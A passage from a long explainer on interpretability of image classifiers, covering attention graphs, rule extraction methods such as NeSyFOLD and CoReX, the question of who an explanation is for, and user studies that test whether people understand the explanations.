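So only a minority of photographs have a second, completely separate region, though such photographs aren't rare. (Shitole and colleagues also give an average of 1.87 separate regions per photograph, but the percentages above imply about 1.2.) The true share could be higher, because wider searches found more regions. The black patches also add artificial edges. When Shitole and colleagues blurred the hidden area instead, small regions were enough for more of the photographs.

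A structured attention graph shows up to three sufficient regions at the top, each with the network's confidence. Below each region are versions of it with one patch removed, then two, and so on. If the ear, eye and muzzle together give a probability of 0.95, for example, the graph might show 0.80 without the eye and 0.30 without the ear. A reader can see that the ear matters more than the eye, and that another region would also be sufficient.

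Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 engineering students in three groups. For each of ten photographs, students saw two versions with different parts hidden and predicted which one the network would more confidently assign to the original class. Students with graphs got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 5.4 for those with I-GOS heatmaps. Guessing would give 5. Students with graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas the heatmap groups were about equally confident either way.

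The comparison favours the graphs, because the questions were about partly hidden images and the graphs list the network's confidence for such images. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the matching parts of the graph. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell significantly without this feature, although they were still better than with heatmaps. The heatmap result is nevertheless striking, because both heatmaps are supposed to show which parts of the picture matter. The graphs took longer to read, and they are still local explanations, since every question was about the photograph that the graph described.

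### From one photograph to many

Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the boundaries between classes to look for an explanation that one photograph shares with many similar ones. If the toy network's only other class always scores 0, the boundary is flat, lies where 3*F*₁ = *F*₂, and separates all huskies from everything else. Networks with more layers after the convolutional ones can have boundaries made of a great many flat pieces.

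The method samples these pieces using the gradient of the gap between the two highest class scores. It then builds walls around the chosen photograph until as few images with other labels as possible remain inside. At each step, it adds the wall that shuts out the fewest images with the same label for each image with a different label. A wall that shuts out 3 huskies and 60 other images (a ratio of 0.05) is therefore better than one that shuts out 20 huskies and 80 other images (0.25).

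The same few boundaries then account for the label of nearly every photograph they enclose. Lam and colleagues display those boundaries as heatmaps on the photographs. This covers more than a single heatmap does, but it may not cover a whole class, because huskies in snow and huskies on sofas might need different boundaries. The viewer still has to work out what the heatmaps have in common.

In *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) used words to combine explanations of different photographs. For a VGG-16 network trained on ten classes, they chose five correctly classified photographs from each class. In each of the last nine convolutional layers, they grouped the channels that were active in the same part of the photograph. A group's importance is the sum of its channels' Grad-CAM weights, and its map is the weighted average of those channels. This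 gave 1,954 maps.

Bianchi and colleagues built an online game to name the maps, and 210 people played it. Each player saw only the highlighted part of a photograph, guessed the class, and typed in the features that had helped. Software then merged similar answers. Hiding the rest of the picture was meant to stop people from describing a patch of grass as a "soccer field", but guessing the class created a similar problem. In a photograph of a church, one map that mainly covered the sky got the labels "steeple" and "cross".

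In a survey of 165 people, the layer-by-layer display scored 5.82 out of 7 for informativeness, compared with 5.02 for Grad-CAM. Their understandability scores, 5.92 and 5.99, did not differ significantly, so people apparently noticed the extra information without feeling that they understood more.

To explain a class as a whole, Bianchi and colleagues averaged the weight of each label over five correctly classified photographs of the class. The result for "tench", a freshwater fish, included "person", probably because anglers like to be photographed with their catch. A highlighted angler in one photograph could be a one-off, but a high average weight suggests that the network has learned to associate people with tench, and a separate TCAV test supported this. However, five photographs are a small sample, and using only correctly classified ones leaves out the mistakes that such an association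 would cause.

### Turning a network into rules

Rule extraction aims to cover a classifier's behaviour on all images at once. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) approximates a convolutional network with a logic program, a list of if-then rules. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) builds on this approach.

The first is to reduce each filter in the last convolutional layer to "on" or "off". For each image, the method squares a channel's activations, adds them up and takes the square root. The filter is on if the result exceeds a threshold,

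*θ* = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation,

calculated over the training images. In the toy photograph, channel 1 has a result of 4 and channel 2 has 2.83. If the training means are 3 and 4 and both standard deviations are 1, the thresholds are 2.5 and 3.1, so channel 1 is on and channel 2 is off.

This produces a table with a row for every image and a column for every filter. A rule-learning program looks for conditions that hold for many images of one class and few images of other classes. If a rule also matches images of the wrong class, the program learns exceptions, just as "birds fly" needs an exception for penguins. ERIC instead uses a method similar to a decision tree.

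The last step is to replace filter numbers with words. ERIC's developers did this by hand. NeSyFOLD takes the ten images that activate a filter most and checks which labelled objects fill the highlighted area. Sawant and Krejčí give an example of a resulting rule: bedroom if bed and pillow and not sink.

This rule is easy to read and applies to every photograph. The breeder could use it on a new picture without running the network. But "bed" here means that a certain filter is above its threshold, which may also happen when there is no bed.

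A complete rule set is harder to use than one rule. In an earlier workshop version of *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar and colleagues printed a set of 9 rules for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, which uses 13 filters. They translate the main kitchen rule as requiring "cabinets", no bed, and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. In the actual rules, though, eight of the 13 filters are called "cabinet", numbered 1 to 8. The conditions for a kitchen include cabinet filter 1 being on and cabinet filter 4 or 8 being on. A person looking at a photograph can see whether there are cabinets, but not which of the eight filters would respond to them.

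The order of the rules matters too. In a set for road scenes, the sixth rule labels an image "forest road" if a certain road filter is off. This rule applies only when the first five don't match, so it sounds absurd when read alone. A single rule from a global explanation can therefore mislead, much as a single heatmap can.

The labels do seem to capture something real. Padalkar and colleagues trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, then wrote their own rule for a class it had never seen, defining a beach as a place with sand and water. The rule recognised 690 of 1,000 beach photographs. They tested it only on beaches, so it is unclear how often it would mistake other places for beaches.

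### What shorter rule sets cost

Padalkar and colleagues measure the size of a rule set by its total number of conditions. They also report fidelity, the share of images to which the rules and the network give the same label:

| Classes | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD after sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 52 conditions, 89% fidelity | 28 conditions, 93% | 12 conditions, 93% |
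| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 118 conditions, 82% | 49 conditions, 85% | 16 conditions, 87% |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 171 conditions, 65% | 131 conditions, 67% | 30 conditions, 70% |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 208 conditions, 39% | 131 conditions, 46% | 65 conditions, 49% |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 626 conditions, 73% | 418 conditions, 75% | 99 conditions, 85% |

The number of rules also grows. NeSyFOLD needed about 12 rules for two kinds of room, 52 for five and 134 for the traffic signs, while ERIC needed 12, 36 and 125. So NeSyFOLD's rule sets are smaller overall mainly because its rules are shorter.

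The rules' accuracy falls along with their fidelity. NeSyFOLD's rules were right 84% of the time with three kinds of room, 64% with five and 42% with ten. With ten, they disagreed with the network on more than half of the images. Padalkar and colleagues attribute much of this to reducing each filter's response to on or off, which discards its strength. In the toy network, channel averages of 1 and 1 give one photograph a husky score of 2, and averages of 1 and 4 give another a score of −1. If both channels count as on in both photographs, every rule gives the same result for both.

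Sparse training retrains the network so that each class strongly activates only a few filters. This made the rule sets much shorter with little or no loss of fidelity, but the rules describe the retrained network, so they don't help someone who needs to understand the original. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) goes further by pushing filters towards on-or-off responses during training, so that less information is lost afterwards.

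The trade-off between coverage and brevity is clearer in the simpler setting of networks that process tables of data, such as income records. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts these networks into complete rule lists that always agree with the original network. The first few rules account for most of the agreement, so a reader can learn most of the network's behaviour quickly but has to read many more rules to cover the remaining cases.

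The evidence that shorter rule sets are easier to understand is mostly indirect. Padalkar and colleagues rely on an earlier experiment in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret, and did not test their own rules on people. They also argue that size matters less to an expert checking one prediction, because the software can print the rule that applied to that image. This is a sensible use of a long rule set, but it turns a global explanation into a local one, which the expert can use without understanding the whole model.

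### Rules about how parts are arranged

An explanation such as "bed and pillow and not sink" leaves out where the bed is. Sometimes two classes differ only in how their parts are arranged, as with ordinary faces and faces whose eyes, nose and mouth have swapped places. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) proposes CoReX, which learns rules about such spatial relations.

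CoReX uses a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation to find the filters that contribute most to a prediction, and treats each one as a concept. It outlines the region where each concept appears and records how the regions relate, such as one being to the right of another. A logic-learning program then looks for rules that separate the images the network assigns to one class from the rest. One such rule classifies an object as a teapot rather than a vase if its spout is to the right of its handle. It applies only to teapots that face right, so even a correct rule may cover only part of a class.

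The rules that Finzel and colleagues learned agreed with the network on 98.6% to 100% of images. These figures are much higher than NeSyFOLD's, but each task had only two classes, and they seem to have tested the rules on the same images used to learn them.

They also switched off filters to test whether the network needed the concepts in the rules. For the faces, switching off those concepts as well as the irrelevant ones reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.99 to 0.30. For the teapots, the score stayed at 1. The teapot rules matched the network's answers almost perfectly, but the network still classified the teapots correctly without the concepts in those rules, perhaps because other parts of the picture were also sufficient.

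Four bird experts ranked explanations of a network that distinguished groups of similar species. They preferred a heatmap combined with a verbal rule to either one alone. Their rankings agreed fairly well for sparrows (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly for blackbirds (0.18).

### Can anyone understand a whole network?

At present, it seems that rules can't describe the whole of a modern network trained on a thousand classes both briefly and accurately. NeSyFOLD used about ten conditions per traffic sign. At that rate, a thousand classes would need nearly 10,000 conditions, and someone who spent ten seconds on each would take about 27 hours to read them once. The results for ten kinds of room also suggest that the rules' predictions would often differ from the network's. Lam and colleagues similarly say that simple models that imitate a whole network are usually too simple to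 imitate a modern one accurately.

Calling these methods "global" can also overstate how much they explain. NeSyFOLD's rules apply to all images but replace only the layers after the last convolution. They don't explain the billions of multiplications in the convolutional layers that determine whether the "bed" filter is on. ERIC can approximate several layers, but it loses more information as the approximations are chained together. Circuits research has the opposite limitation, because it explains how a few units work but not most of the network.

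People can grasp a simpler model that usually gives the same answers as the classifier. Such a model is useful for finding broad patterns, such as a link between anglers and tench. It is a riskier guide to unusual images, because a model can match a network's outputs by a different mechanism and then fail on unfamiliar data, as Sawant and Krejčí warn about a related kind of imitation.

The risk is smaller if the rules make the decision. A hospital could use NeSyFOLD's rules in place of the network's final layers, and the rule on the screen would then be the one that produced the label. This has usually reduced accuracy in convolutional networks, but *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* reports that a vision transformer with a rule-based final layer was 5.14% more accurate than the standard version. People would still understand only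 the model's last step, and they would have to trust the labels on the filters or concepts that feed into it.

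## Who the explanation is for

A hospital that displayed NeSyFOLD's rules would still have to decide who would read them. The rules about bedrooms and kitchens use words everybody knows, but a rule about a chest scan would probably need words like "nodule", which help a radiologist more than a patient. The filter numbers behind the rule would help only an engineer.

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, adopt the view that people should ask only to whom a system is interpretable, not whether it is. They define interpretability as the degree to which someone gains, and can use, the information the system provides about its decisions and inner workings. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reach a similar position, starting from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons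 that make something clear or easy to understand. They point out that the choice of details and the clarity of the result both depend on the audience, so their own definition of explainability begins "Given a certain audience".

Samek and colleagues describe a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, with an explanation that lists how much each ingredient contributed. Everyone understands "cement" and "water", but "blast furnace slag" may mean something only to a specialist. They add that a lay person may want a picture, even an approximate one, while an expert may prefer precise technical terms. This fits poorly with their proposal to measure interpretability by the file size of a heatmap, which is the same for every viewer.

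### Knowledge and purpose

Tomsett and colleagues sort people by their role. For a system that advises doctors on diagnosis, the *creators* are the software company, and the *operators* are the medical staff who enter the data and receive the output. *Executors* make the decision, and the *decision-subject* is the patient. *Data-subjects* are the people whose records were used to train the system, and *examiners* might come from a medical regulator. One person can have several roles. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the executor is the doctor, who acts on the advice, or the patient, who has the final say on treatment.

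Each role has its own goals. Creators want to improve the system, and decision-subjects may want to challenge a decision. Data-subjects may want to know what would happen if they had their records deleted. In a neural network, deleting records doesn't change the model until someone retrains it. These goals can conflict. A loan applicant would like to know how to get a better risk score, but the lender may worry that applicants will use that information to manipulate their scores.

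Describing an audience by its knowledge of machine learning, its knowledge of the subject and its purpose is clearer than describing it by role. Roles are a convenient shorthand, but *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that they mix up what people know with what they need. For example, creators usually know the most about machine learning and need detailed tools for finding faults, while an auditor might want the same detail without the same expertise.

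Suppose an insurer charges more for huskies and uses a classifier to sort the photographs that customers send in:

| Person | Knows networks | Knows dogs | Purpose | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Well | Slightly | Find out why photographs with snow go wrong | What each channel contributed, for and against |
| Breeder | Slightly | Well | Check one label | Which ears or markings counted |
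| Customer | Slightly | Slightly | Contest the price | What would have to differ for the label to change |
| Auditor | Slightly | Slightly | Look for unfair patterns | How the background affects labels across many photographs |

The customer and the auditor know equally little, but an explanation that serves one would be nearly useless to the other. The engineer's row follows *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which states that developers may need all the evidence, including negative evidence, at the highest resolution, while coarse explanations may be enough for ordinary users.

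### Machine-learning experts and lay people

Few experiments give the same task to people with and without knowledge of machine learning. Fel and colleagues did so with CRAFT, their method for factorising a layer's activations into directions. They recruited 36 machine-learning experts and 37 people with no particular knowledge of computer vision, all unpaid volunteers.

In one task, participants saw five pieces of photographs from the same class and tried to find the one that came from a different concept. They did this for ordinary CRAFT concepts and for sub-concepts. CRAFT finds sub-concepts by taking the 10% of images that activate a concept most and factorising their activations again in an earlier layer. In another task, participants saw one piece and chose whether it fitted better with the images of the concept or those of the sub-concept.

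| | Experts | Lay people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% | 20% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% | 20% |
| Chose the sub-concept | 76.1% | 75.0% | 50% |

The experts found more intruders, but their knowledge of networks may not be the reason. People can notice that one of five pictures shows something different without knowing how a network works. The experts may simply have had more practice with this kind of image, and Fel and colleagues do not report whether the gap between the groups is statistically significant. They report that sub-concepts significantly helped lay people (a gain of 6.0 points) but not experts (4.6 points). The difference between these gains is too small to conclude that lay people benefited more.

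Knowledge probably matters more when the explanation is a formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, label units with logical combinations such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". They choose the combination by its overlap with the unit's activations, as in Network Dissection. They write that such labels are meant for researchers and developers. To judge one, a person has to follow the logic and deeply understand the task the network learned, which limits the pool of suitable participants. They settled for 100 people from an online platform who had proven skills in evaluating and training AI systems, and excluded three who finished suspiciously fast.

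Simpler labels are typically less accurate than complex ones, according to *Beyond Top Activations*. Even simple judgements take time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants worked out what two units of a vision model responded to (bare tree branches and bodies of water), then estimated how strongly the units would respond to images. This took 25 minutes on average, even though the researchers had reduced the scale to low, medium and high. At that rate, one person would need more than ten weeks of full-time work to get through the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer.

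### Birdwatchers

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) varied knowledge of AI and knowledge of the subject separately. They interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The participants covered all nine combinations of low, medium and high knowledge of birds and of AI.

Each participant saw three real identifications, one correct and two wrong, with four kinds of explanation: a heatmap, similar training photographs, a list of weighted concepts, and a prototype explanation, which uses boxes to match parts of the photograph to parts of stored examples. The explanations were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to the app's model.

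People who knew more about birds could learn more from the same heatmap. When the app mistook a marsh wren for a house wren, one experienced birder worked out why from the heatmap, which did not single out the white eyebrow that marsh wrens have and house wrens lack. Someone who did not know about the eyebrow would have no reason to notice this.

Participants who knew more about birds were also more critical of the explanations. Four participants complained that concepts such as "long beak" and "white body" were too general, and all four had been birding for years or could identify most local birds. One of them suggested terms like "rump" and "wingbars" instead. Another criticised the prototypes that showed feet, because very few species differ in their feet.

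The effect of AI knowledge is less clear. Kim and colleagues conclude that the numbers in the concept explanations overwhelmed people who knew little about AI, whereas people who knew a lot found every explanation intuitive. But one of the four interviewees who found the concept explanations overwhelming or unattractive worked with AI in daily life, and another interviewee who worked with AI in daily life had no idea whether a value of 1.7 was good.

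People's reasons for wanting explanations mattered too. Fourteen participants wanted to use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves. Four of them also wanted to learn to take photographs the app could recognise more easily, and one of the four dismissed heatmaps because they would not lead anyone to take a different picture. Only participants who knew a lot about AI talked about using explanations to give the developers feedback.

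But 14 of the 20 people interviewed, including some at every level of both kinds of knowledge, named the prototype explanation as a favourite. Each combination of knowledge levels had only one to three people, so the interviews can't establish how common any opinion is. They also recorded what people liked and expected to use, rather than what they understood.

### Clinicians

Clinicians usually know their subject well but know much less about networks. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate foetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone at first, then with a network's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation.

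The network compares a new image with prototypes, which are parts of its training images, and adds up the similarities, giving each prototype a weight. The explanation showed the most important matches with heatmaps. By removing small weights, the researchers made four prototypes account for 80% of the network's reasoning on average, up from 42%.

Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the network's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. Only the first drop was statistically significant. The network's own error was 9.4 days, so most participants would probably have done better by copying its answers.

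Individual results varied widely around the averages. Between the last two stages, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the explanations, because everyone went through the stages in the same order. One person whose error fell by 2.8 days said that the explanations had not really influenced the estimates.

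The evidence that explanations reduced trust is weak. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), a doctoral thesis that reports the same study, concludes that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they do not match how users reason. The published article is more cautious, and its figures support that caution. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" did not change significantly, going from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5. Participants' comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice fell significantly, from 4.3 to 3.5, but this change covers the whole study, so the explanations may not have caused it.

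These clinicians were experts in ultrasound but not in this task. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, and they have no training in judging age by eye. None of the participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before. The participants' age, clinical experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would improve, but those who improved tended to say afterwards that the explanations were helpful.

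Clinicians also disagree about which kind of explanation they want. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, five highly experienced gastroenterologists with some knowledge of machine learning assessed five explanation methods. Three had a positive impression of Grad-CAM heatmaps, one had a mixed impression and one a negative one. They gave five different answers when asked which method they preferred, and one of them wanted no explanations. That gastroenterologist was still positive about using two of the methods to develop models, so one person can need different explanations for different purposes.

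An explanation can improve people's results without improving their understanding of the network. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about 25% less time. But they had already seen the images once, and a bright patch over a tumour shows people where to look even if they have no interest in the network. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Six ophthalmologists graded eye photographs alone, then with the network's prediction and confidence, and then with boxes around the most important regions as well, though three of the six also co-wrote the study.

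### When a novice is satisfied and an expert is not

Some explanations seem fine to a novice and wrong to an expert. La Rosa and Gilpin found such a case when participants rated labels for the units of a network that distinguishes bird species. An older method had labelled some units simply "bird", although most of the highlighted areas showed only heads or only wings. Participants still gave these labels high scores for precision, meaning that the label was as specific as the images. On average, the older method's labels scored 3.22 out of 5 for precision, and La Rosa and Gilpin's more specific labels scored 3.27.

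A developer would reject the label "bird". Every photograph in the collection shows a bird, so the label doesn't show how the network tells species apart. Participants recognized this too when asked how relevant the labels were to the task, rating the older method's labels 2.59 and the more specific ones 4.30.

Whether "bird" is interpretable to the novice depends on the definition. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require only that the explanation make the model's functioning clear or easy to understand, and the novice would say that it did. Tomsett and colleagues also require that the person gain information and be able to use it. Suppose the unit responds only to heads, and the novice looks at a photograph of a bird whose head is behind a leaf. The label "bird" would lead the novice to expect a strong activation, but there would be almost none. Even if interpretability is relative to an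 audience, the audience's satisfaction isn't enough, because people can be satisfied with a label and still misunderstand the unit.

Experts can also object to an explanation when their doubts are about the network. An ornithologist knows how species differ, but not which differences a network uses. One sonographer complained that the explanations marked a part of the skull that nobody can analyse with the naked eye, then added that perhaps the algorithm could. If the network does rely on that area, the explanation is accurate and has served its purpose by letting the sonographer question the network.

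The novice is in more danger when the label itself is wrong. One Merlin user warned that a convincing explanation of a misidentification would harm people who are trying to learn, because they would remember the wrong bird. Making explanations easier for lay people could increase this risk. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, explain predictions with simple line drawings, which they found helped lay people to diagnose skin lesions. A computer adjusts the strokes of each drawing to minimise

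*L* = −sim(drawing, photograph) − *λ* sim(drawing, predicted label) + *μ* × curvature,

where "sim" is a similarity calculated with CLIP, the network that matches images with text, and *λ* and *μ* set the importance of the last two terms. The middle term pulls the drawing towards whatever label the classifier has predicted. If the classifier mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma, the drawing should therefore look somewhat more like a melanoma than it otherwise would. A dermatologist might notice a line that does not belong there, but the lay people for whom the drawing is intended probably would not.

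### Does this make interpretability subjective?

One objection is that if interpretability changes with the audience, it is a matter of opinion, and a developer could call any network interpretable by finding someone who is happy with the explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede that it is hard to gauge objectively whether somebody has understood something. *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease*, a review of systems that outline the heart in scans, likewise states that interpretability is hard to measure because it is subjective.

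One way to avoid the problem is to measure only the model or the explanation, for example by counting parameters. Such counts are objective, but they do not measure how well people understand the model, as the tiny toy network shows.

A better reply is that "relative" does not mean "subjective". Whether a shelf is within reach depends on who is reaching, but a tape measure can settle the question for any particular person. Tomsett and colleagues similarly expect interpretability to be quantifiable, and refer to earlier work that defines it by how well a specified person or machine performs a specified task. In its simplest form, the benefit of an explanation for an audience *A* and a task *T* is

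benefit(*A*, *T*) = performance of *A* on *T* with the explanation − performance without it.

In Nicolson and colleagues' study, the ten clinicians' error fell from 15.7 to 14.3 days, an estimated benefit of 1.4 days. This figure could be wrong, because the group was small and practice may have contributed, but anyone can test it by repeating the experiment. The calculation works only if the task requires understanding the network, and estimating the age of a foetus may not.

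The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the choice of group. Sonographers are a natural audience to specify, but the change among them ranged from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted who would improve or get worse. Smaller groups might give more uniform results, but if each group were a single person, the measurement would not predict how anyone else would do. Researchers can at least report the spread along with the average, so that a hospital knows some of its staff may do worse.

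Better explanations may also reduce the spread. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that it could come from a mismatch between the explanations and how clinicians reason, in which case training or a closer link to diagnostic guidelines might help. An audience can also change over time. Rahman et al. (2026), who studied decision-support tools for clinicians in general, found that explanations are critical for establishing initial trust but matter less as people gain expertise and get used to a tool. A result from someone's first week with a classifier may therefore not hold a year later.

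The more basic problem in medicine is that researchers seldom consult the intended audience. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, a systematic review, found very few articles that used feedback from medical experts to assess whether the proposed system would be useful in practice.

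## How people's understanding is tested

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is the simplest test, but their answers can be wrong. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), participants rated their understanding of an explanation method. The average rating was 3.7 out of 5 after an introduction to the method, 3.8 after a task that used it, and 3.5 after participants learned how well they had done. Several said they had expected a better score, and none said they had expected a worse one.

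Such ratings measure the feeling of understanding, so researchers test actual understanding with tasks that should be hard to do without it. A participant might predict the label a network will give a new photograph, click on the part of a photograph that activates a unit, or describe what the unit responds to.

### Predicting the network's output

Simulatability is how well a person can predict what a model will do with new images. For class labels, the score is

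simulatability = (images where the person's prediction matches the network's label) / (all test images).

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* traces the idea back to Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, whose definition of interpretability also relies on prediction. The score compares a person's answer with the network's label and ignores the true one. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird classifier, justifies this by noting that someone can name the bird correctly but fail to predict the network's mistake, or predict the mistake without knowing the bird.

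*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, a person predicts the classifier's output for an image. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the output for one image, then predicts the output for an altered version of that image. The students in Shitole and colleagues' study did something close to counterfactual simulation when they compared partly hidden versions of a photograph.

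Researchers also have to decide whether people can see the explanation during the test. Suppose a useless method drew a blue border around every photograph the network labels "husky". People who could see the border would soon predict every label without knowing anything about how the network recognises huskies. Hiding the explanation during the test prevents them from reading the label from the border, so they have to apply what they learned earlier.

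Experiments with people are slow and hard to scale, so some researchers use language models in place of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can do the task without using the explanation. Even if they did use it, their success would not show that people could do the same.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran one of the largest tests of this kind. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person saw five photographs with the network's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs, and did this three times. Most participants also saw a heatmap with each of the first five photographs, but nobody saw heatmaps during the test. The measure is

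utility = average accuracy of people who saw explanations / average accuracy of people who saw none.

There were three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. Half the labels participants saw were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 classified foxes as kit foxes or red foxes and was again wrong half the time.

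| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

(SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of a photograph. The unrelated map marks visually striking areas, and tests whether any heatmap helps simply by making people pay attention.)

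In the husky task, people correctly predicted 62% of the labels without explanations and 82% with Grad-CAM. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant gains. In the leaf task, the significant gains came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. No heatmap helped in the fox task.

Heatmaps may have failed in the fox task because they show where the evidence is but not what it is, and both kinds of fox have ears. To test this idea, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look. The more similar they were, the less the heatmaps helped, and similarity was high in the fox task for every method. However, the comparison covers only three tasks, which differ in many other ways.

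Samek and colleagues suggested using a heatmap's compressed file size to measure how hard it is to understand. In the experiment's husky task, heatmaps with smaller files were clearly more useful, but in the leaf task there was no clear relationship between file size and usefulness.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later used the same procedure in *VisionLogic* to test explanations based on concepts. Their method finds a few units whose contributions are enough to produce the network's label. It then blurs parts of the photograph until one of those units falls below a threshold, and shows people the region whose blurring caused the drop. They compared it with CRAFT and with ACE, which groups similar pieces of photographs, and analysed answers from 465 people.

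| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Concepts are supposed to show what the evidence is as well as where, so the results for ACE and CRAFT are disappointing. People did significantly better with VisionLogic than with no explanation in the husky task, and significantly better than with ACE or CRAFT in the first two tasks. In the fox task, even VisionLogic did not help them.

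These ratios are not comparable between tasks. People without explanations predicted 89% of the otter and beaver labels, so the highest possible utility was 1.12, and VisionLogic's 1.10 is close to that limit. On the fox task, people without explanations predicted 86% of the labels, up from 60% in 2022, so explanations had less room to improve their accuracy.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

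HIVE instead tests whether explanations help people notice when a network is wrong. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each, comparing Grad-CAM with three networks with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches and shows it as a heatmap. ProtoPNet compares parts of the photograph with stored parts of training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

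In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct class. The photographs were of birds, and the researchers hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
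|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

The last row covers photographs that the network classified correctly. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network was wrong, people picked the correct class 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

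Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one already believes. This seems likely, but no group judged predictions without explanations, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations added to the bias.

Participants also tried to pick the class the network had predicted, which is a direct test of simulatability. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap shows the most evidence, so participants only had to find the reddest of four maps. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. People can therefore miss the answer even when the explanation contains it. In this case, the maps for the leading classes probably looked too similar.

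Another problem with the prototype methods was that people's judgements of how similar two parts looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's own scores (0.06, where 1 is a perfect match). Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the tree itself was not the obstacle.

Critics have objected to the design of HIVE, the test by Kim and colleagues. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with heatmaps, scores and weights, and a ProtoTree prediction can take ten steps. Kim and colleagues showed mainly the matched parts for ProtoPNet and let people decide only the last two steps for ProtoTree. Colin and colleagues (2022) call such simplifications unfair, because a test should also measure the effect of complexity. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the activation values and sorts the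 prototypes by class, although many of these networks don't reach decisions that way. It also argues that people can't reliably rate vague qualities on fine scales. The results are therefore better evidence about the simplified explanations than about the full ones.

### A short rule that people could not apply

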